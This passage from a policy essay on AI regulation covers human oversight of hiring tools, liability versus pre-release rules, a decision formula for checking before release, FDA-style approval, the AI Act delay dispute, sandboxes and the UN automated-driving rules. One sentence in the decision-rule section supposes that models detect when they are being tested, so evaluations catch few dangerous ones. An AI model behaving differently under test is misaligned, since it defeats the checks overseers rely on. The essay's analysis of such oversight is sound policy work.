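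In the invented example, the share of wrong decisions that remain after human review rises from 2% to 4.5% within a year. Nobody has changed the tool, so the increase does not trigger a new conformity assessment. The employer still has to provide competent reviewers, but no rule sets a date for checking whether they catch as many errors as the vendor's trial suggested. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to retest oversight, and whether new staff or a software update should trigger a retest.

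Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. But if the fall reflects lost skill, recruiters who no longer read whole piles of applications could lose theirs too.

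Reviewers can come to rely on a machine's advice less over time, as well as more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. A review should therefore measure both missed errors and wrongful overrides, using planted cases of similar difficulty each time. If reviewers are catching fewer errors than before, the employer can shorten the queue, rotate the reviewers or have them judge some applications without the tool. It should then measure again, since any of these changes might not work.

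### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. The research suggested that people could not reliably provide the oversight the policies called for. They accepted bad advice from the tools, rejected good advice and sometimes introduced their own biases.

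According to Green, a rule that relies on such oversight causes two further problems. It makes people think a flawed algorithm is safe to use, and it shifts the blame from those who chose the algorithm to the person operating it. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The vendors also blamed the officers. Better detective work might have prevented this arrest, but the detective did not make the decision to buy and use the system.

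The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion might suggest. Green cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Article 14 of the AI Act also treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied, not as a substitute for a sound product. A tool that is too inaccurate fails Article 15 however good its reviewers are. But Article 15 requires only "appropriate" accuracy, and a vendor could argue that a mediocre tool's accuracy is appropriate because a recruiter always makes the final decision. Green's criticism applies fully to that argument unless the vendor can show that the recruiter catches the errors.

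The better reply is to test oversight and allow use only if it works, as Green also proposes. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The AI Act could partly achieve the same result. Employers must follow a tool's instructions for use, so a vendor could require in them that reviewers catch at least half of a set of planted errors every six months, and that the employer stop using the tool if they don't. Few vendors will volunteer a condition that could drive customers away, but a harmonised standard could encourage them to. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.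 Langer and colleagues worry about the cost for small businesses. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, which would be used where a checklist gives no clear answer.

Testing would not answer all of Green's objections. Even if reviewers catch every error, the system may be one that an employer or a police force should not use at all, and good test results make such a system harder to oppose. Green would let the public decide whether to use it. The AI Act requires a private employer to inform workers and applicants, but not to ask for their approval.

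## Arguments over how much to require before release

Green's proposal that a government agency should prove its human oversight works before adopting an algorithm is one position in an older argument about how much anyone should have to prove in advance. Governments demand years of evidence before a company can sell a medicine and almost none before it can sell a spreadsheet program. People who disagree about where AI belongs between the two mostly accept the same premises:

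1. A check before release can prevent harm, while a later check can only limit it.
2. Before release, nobody knows much about how people will use a system or what will go wrong.
3. Use supplies that knowledge, but only by exposing people to the system.
4. The longer people use a system, the more they depend on it and the harder it is to withdraw.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is still easy to change, nobody can foresee which changes it needs, and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is now usually called Collingridge's dilemma. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads.

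The dilemma is worse for some systems than for others. Early tests are good at finding gross faults, and people can partly control how much they come to depend on a system. A hospital can switch off its tumour detector next year if its radiologists still read some scans without it, but probably can't if it has let half its radiologists go. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

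### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if no regulator checks its product. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that rules set in advance work better than liability if the regulator knows at least as much about the risk as the company does, if the company could not pay for all the harm, or if it would probably escape a lawsuit. He also considered administrative costs, which favour liability because courts deal only with the cases that go wrong, while a regulator has to deal with every product.

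The vendor of an applicant-ranking tool usually knows more about its data and model than any authority does, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than requirements before release. A start-up may be unable to pay damages, but the main difficulty with liability is that the vendor may not be sued. Suppose the tool unlawfully rejects 10,000 older applicants, who lose €1,000 each, and only 2% of them find out and win compensation. The harm is €10 million but the vendor pays €200,000, so it has no financial reason to spend €500,000 on testing that would have prevented all of the harm.

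The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help patients more than applicants. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It compensates people for injury, so a patient whose tumour the software missed may be able to use it. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so a rejected applicant still has to rely on discrimination law.

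For a model that could cause a catastrophe, the developer's ability to pay matters most. A developer worth €1 trillion that caused €10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and liability for the rest would not make it any more careful. It might also avoid being sued, for example if nobody could prove that its model had helped a terrorist make a weapon. The developer knows far more about the model than a regulator does, which on Shavell's reasoning counts against detailed rules. But a regulator can reduce that disadvantage by getting access to the model, whereas it cannot make a developer able to pay for damage that exceeds the company's value.

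Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. An authority can set a minimum that it is able to check, and the threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to deal with dangers that only it knows about.

### A rule for deciding

The choice between releasing a system now and checking it first can be written as a comparison. Checking first is better if

p × c × h × d × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × b × t

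The left side is the harm the check prevents on average, where p is the chance that the system is bad, c is the chance that the check would catch a bad system, h is the harm a bad system does each month, d is the number of months before monitoring exposes the fault and the company withdraws the system, and r is the share of the harm that can be put right afterwards. The right side is the benefit lost by delaying a good system, where b is the benefit per month and t is the delay in months.

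Suppose a hiring tool has a 10% chance of being bad and a check would catch a bad one 60% of the time. A bad tool does €2 million of harm a month, a good one brings €400,000 of benefit a month, and the check takes four months. The expected cost of the delay is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 4, or €1.44 million. The harm prevented depends on how fast monitoring works and how much of the harm is reversible:

| Time until withdrawal | Share of harm that is reversible | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
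| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 80% | €0.07 million | Release now |
| 3 months | None | €0.36 million | Release now |
| 30 months | 80% | €0.72 million | Release now |
| 30 months | None | €3.6 million | Check first |

The pre-release check is worth the wait if monitoring would take more than 12 months to raise an alarm and none of the harm is reversible, or more than 60 months if 80% of it is. Monitoring could realistically take anywhere from 3 to 30 months, since poor reporting alone could account for that difference.

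A catastrophe may happen too fast for monitoring to limit the damage, so the only measure of harm the rule needs is the size of the loss. Suppose a model could cause €10 trillion of irreversible damage, a three-month check would catch half of all such models, and a safe model brings €1 billion of benefit a month. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the check prevents €5 billion of expected harm at a cost of €3 billion in lost benefit. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only €0.5 billion. The check breaks even when the chance is about six in 10,000.

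Two people who agree on every other number can reach opposite conclusions about how much to require before release if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does. Evidence won't easily settle their disagreement, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe per release is below six in 10,000 would take about 5,000 model releases without one.

The quality of the check matters just as much, because a poor one does little to justify delaying a release. If models can detect when they are being tested and the check catches only 5% of dangerous ones, it prevents just €0.5 billion of harm even when one model in 1,000 is dangerous.

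The rule does not account for good systems that the check wrongly rejects. It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, although the employer saves the money and the applicant loses the job.

### Approval on the model of medicines

American law has required companies to show that new drugs are safe before selling them since 1938. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for more evidence on thalidomide, which kept it off the American market. In other countries the drug caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law explained. Both sides had to rely on estimates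 because patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug are much harder to identify than patients injured by a bad one.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for dangerous algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are "safe-by-design" before building or releasing them. It also calls for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until independent evaluators are satisfied.

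The demand for proof of safety before a model is built goes further than medicines law, which lets a company make a drug and, with permission, try it on volunteers. Nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator could set conditions for building one, such as secure computers and tests at fixed points during training, but meeting them would not prove the model safe.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They identified four ways in which approval fits the most capable models badly:

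- The product is hard to define, because a pill has a fixed composition but a model keeps changing.
- Nobody can list the possible harms or put probabilities on them, so it is unclear what a trial should measure.
- The risks can spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model can harm people who have never used it.
- Many parties share the work, including the developer of the model, the companies that adapt it and the organisations that use it.

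Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties, and they did not conclude that approval is impossible.

Their objections are much weaker for a tumour detector, which has a stated use and measurable errors and already needs approval in both the EU and the United States. For general-purpose models, uncertainty about harm makes an approval hard to justify, but it also leaves a developer with little basis for saying a release is safe. The spread of risk is arguably a reason for stricter control before release, since people who never chose to use the model cannot protect themselves by avoiding it.

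### Relying on duties after release

The American car regulator does most of its checking after sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator tests some models already on the market and can order recalls. Adam Thierer defended this general approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. The AI Act's rules for hiring tools are closer to the American car system than the Act's reputation suggests, because vendors certify their own tools.

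Critics who think the EU AI Act demands too much object mainly to the number and complexity of its requirements. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. In her view, its standards must cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that works in one field may be close to meaningless in another. Companies must also combine the Act's assessments with those required by other laws, and few notified bodies can do both. She adds that only a handful of leading developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk.

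The complaint about the threshold is the least convincing of these, because few other companies train models anywhere near it. Raposo argues more convincingly that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, time and money to work through them. If small vendors give up or guess, applicants may be no better protected than they would be under simpler rules. But she does not show that duties after release would protect applicants instead. A vendor with no test results from before release has nothing to compare its monitoring data with, so cutting the early requirements would also weaken the later ones.

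In a 2026 open letter, civil-society groups call for checks on developers' declarations. Uuk reports that the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed the letter to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups also want the Commission to use its existing powers by following its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Developers would have more reason to report their tests accurately if they expected officials to repeat them, and checking declarations would not require anyone to wait for approval. The groups argue that European companies would benefit too.

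### The dispute over delaying the AI Act

The same disagreements came up when the EU considered postponing its high-risk rules. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They said unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. In DIGITAL SME's *Joint Letter*, smaller technology companies asked for a delay because the standards would not be ready in time. Less than a week after the chief executives' letter, 52 experts, academics and organisations told the Commission in EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) that they opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the Act.

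Businesses disagreed about the form of the delay. Niestadt records that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to start only once standards and guidance existed. The telecommunications industry wanted another year after that. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, preferred the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose.

The Commission estimated that businesses would save €68 million to €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The estimate leaves out the harm the delay could cause. If each unlawfully rejected applicant loses €5,000, an invented figure, the delay would cost more than it saves if it led to more than 13,600 such rejections across the EU at the low estimate of savings, or 40,800 at the high one. Nobody has published an estimate of how many it would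 lead to. That number would depend partly on how many rejections the rules could have prevented in 2026, with the standards unfinished and many national authorities not yet in place.

Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the debate put too much blame on the standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that companies can show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. On this view, governments were granting a delay that their own lateness had partly made necessary.

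Another objection to the delay was that some sensitive systems could stay permanently outside the rules because the Act does not apply retroactively, as Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The delay gives vendors of hiring tools sixteen more months to put a design on sale and gain the exemption for older systems. The exemption is permanent only for private customers and only while the design stays much the same, but some vendors will meet both conditions. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a coalition that includes Amnesty International and Access Now complains more broadly that the final deal delayed safeguards, weakened transparency and created new loopholes.

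Raposo is unhappy with the delay for the opposite reason. She argues that unless the standards arrive, a company that did not know how to comply in 2026 may still not know in December 2027. Both camps think the extra time will be wasted unless governments and standards bodies use it.

### Release in stages

A company can also split the release decision into smaller ones by offering a system to a few customers, studying the results and then expanding. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with four versions of increasing size between February and November. Similarly, the EU can give a promising drug a conditional authorisation, which lasts one year and can be renewed, while the company completes its studies.

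The pace of expansion determines how many people a hidden fault can reach. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the company should be prepared for up to 3k failures on average:

(3/n) × kn = 3k

A tenfold expansion therefore risks about 30 failures, and a doubling about six. Going from 300 uses to 300,000 takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings. If each stage lasts a month, a company that doubles each time needs ten months instead of three. If failures take a year to appear, as missed tumours can, even three stages take three years.

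Staging works well for harms that are individually small and easy to notice. It is much less useful against a single catastrophic failure, which could happen at any stage. It also does not help once a developer has let people download a model.

### Sandboxes and supervised testing

To use a regulatory sandbox, a company agrees a plan with an authority. The plan covers a limited period before release and can include trials on real users. The amendment by the European Parliament and Council requires every member state to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The AI Office may also set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

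At the end, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance, and notified bodies must take the report into account. This could shorten the assessment of a face-recognition system. The report is less useful to the vendor of a hiring tool, which does not undergo outside assessment, though it would help if an authority later questioned the tool.

Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for a sandbox. A participant that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward for letting a regulator watch. She also cites a January 2026 warning from European data protection authorities that the proposed EU-level sandbox gave them no explicit role. The amended Article 57 has since partly addressed that concern by requiring data protection authorities to take part in supervision where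 a sandbox involves personal data. How the authorities will work together is still unsettled.

Under Article 60, a company can also test a system in real conditions outside a sandbox. It submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, and in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

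These conditions protect people but also limit what a test can show. If an employer tried the hiring tool on 6,000 applications over six months without a known failure, that would put the failure rate below about 0.05%, a much lower limit than a test on 299 cases could establish. But the result covers only applicants who agreed to take part, and older applicants who distrust the software may refuse. A test of a tumour detector may end before anyone learns which tumours the detector missed.

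Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to products such as medical devices and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft. A country that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission first. Article 60a keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the one requiring that decisions be reversible, presumably because a driverless car's maneuvers can't be reversed. In November 2026 the Commission briefed national representatives on the frameworks for autonomous vehicles, according to Uuk.

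### The UN rules for automated driving

The most developed attempt to combine early and late checks is a set of UN rules for cars that drive themselves. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, approved them on 24 June 2026. A manufacturer has to supply four kinds of evidence:

- an audited safety management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and maintains the driving system throughout its life
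- a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)
- monitoring and reports once the cars are in use, supported by a device in each car that records safety data

Under the January draft, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", which lets regulators learn from cars already on the road (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

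The new global rules require a driverless car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard is closer to the benchmark Koopman wanted than to the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and it is just as hard to measure. The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with a pass mark, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

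That choice makes sense for failures too rare to count beforehand. If the safety case assumes that the car will recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain, a reviewer can ask for the evidence, and reports from the road can later show whether the assumption was wrong. But a reviewer can accept a weak argument because it is well written, and two authorities may disagree about the same safety case. Officials have been working on guidance to make interpretation more consistent.

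The World Forum adopted the rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU countries, Japan and Britain, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Differences between authorities therefore matter, because a lenient one could allow cars onto roads in other member countries. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

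The version under the 1958 agreement, expected to become UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. The formal notice by the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives governments six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That many objections seem unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous in favour.

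Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each government must put the 1998 version into effect through its own domestic procedures. American officials planned to publish the draft for public comment, and China has been preparing a national regulation with more detailed requirements. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, under which an approval authority or its technical service assesses the driving system. A manufacturer can therefore apply there without waiting for January.
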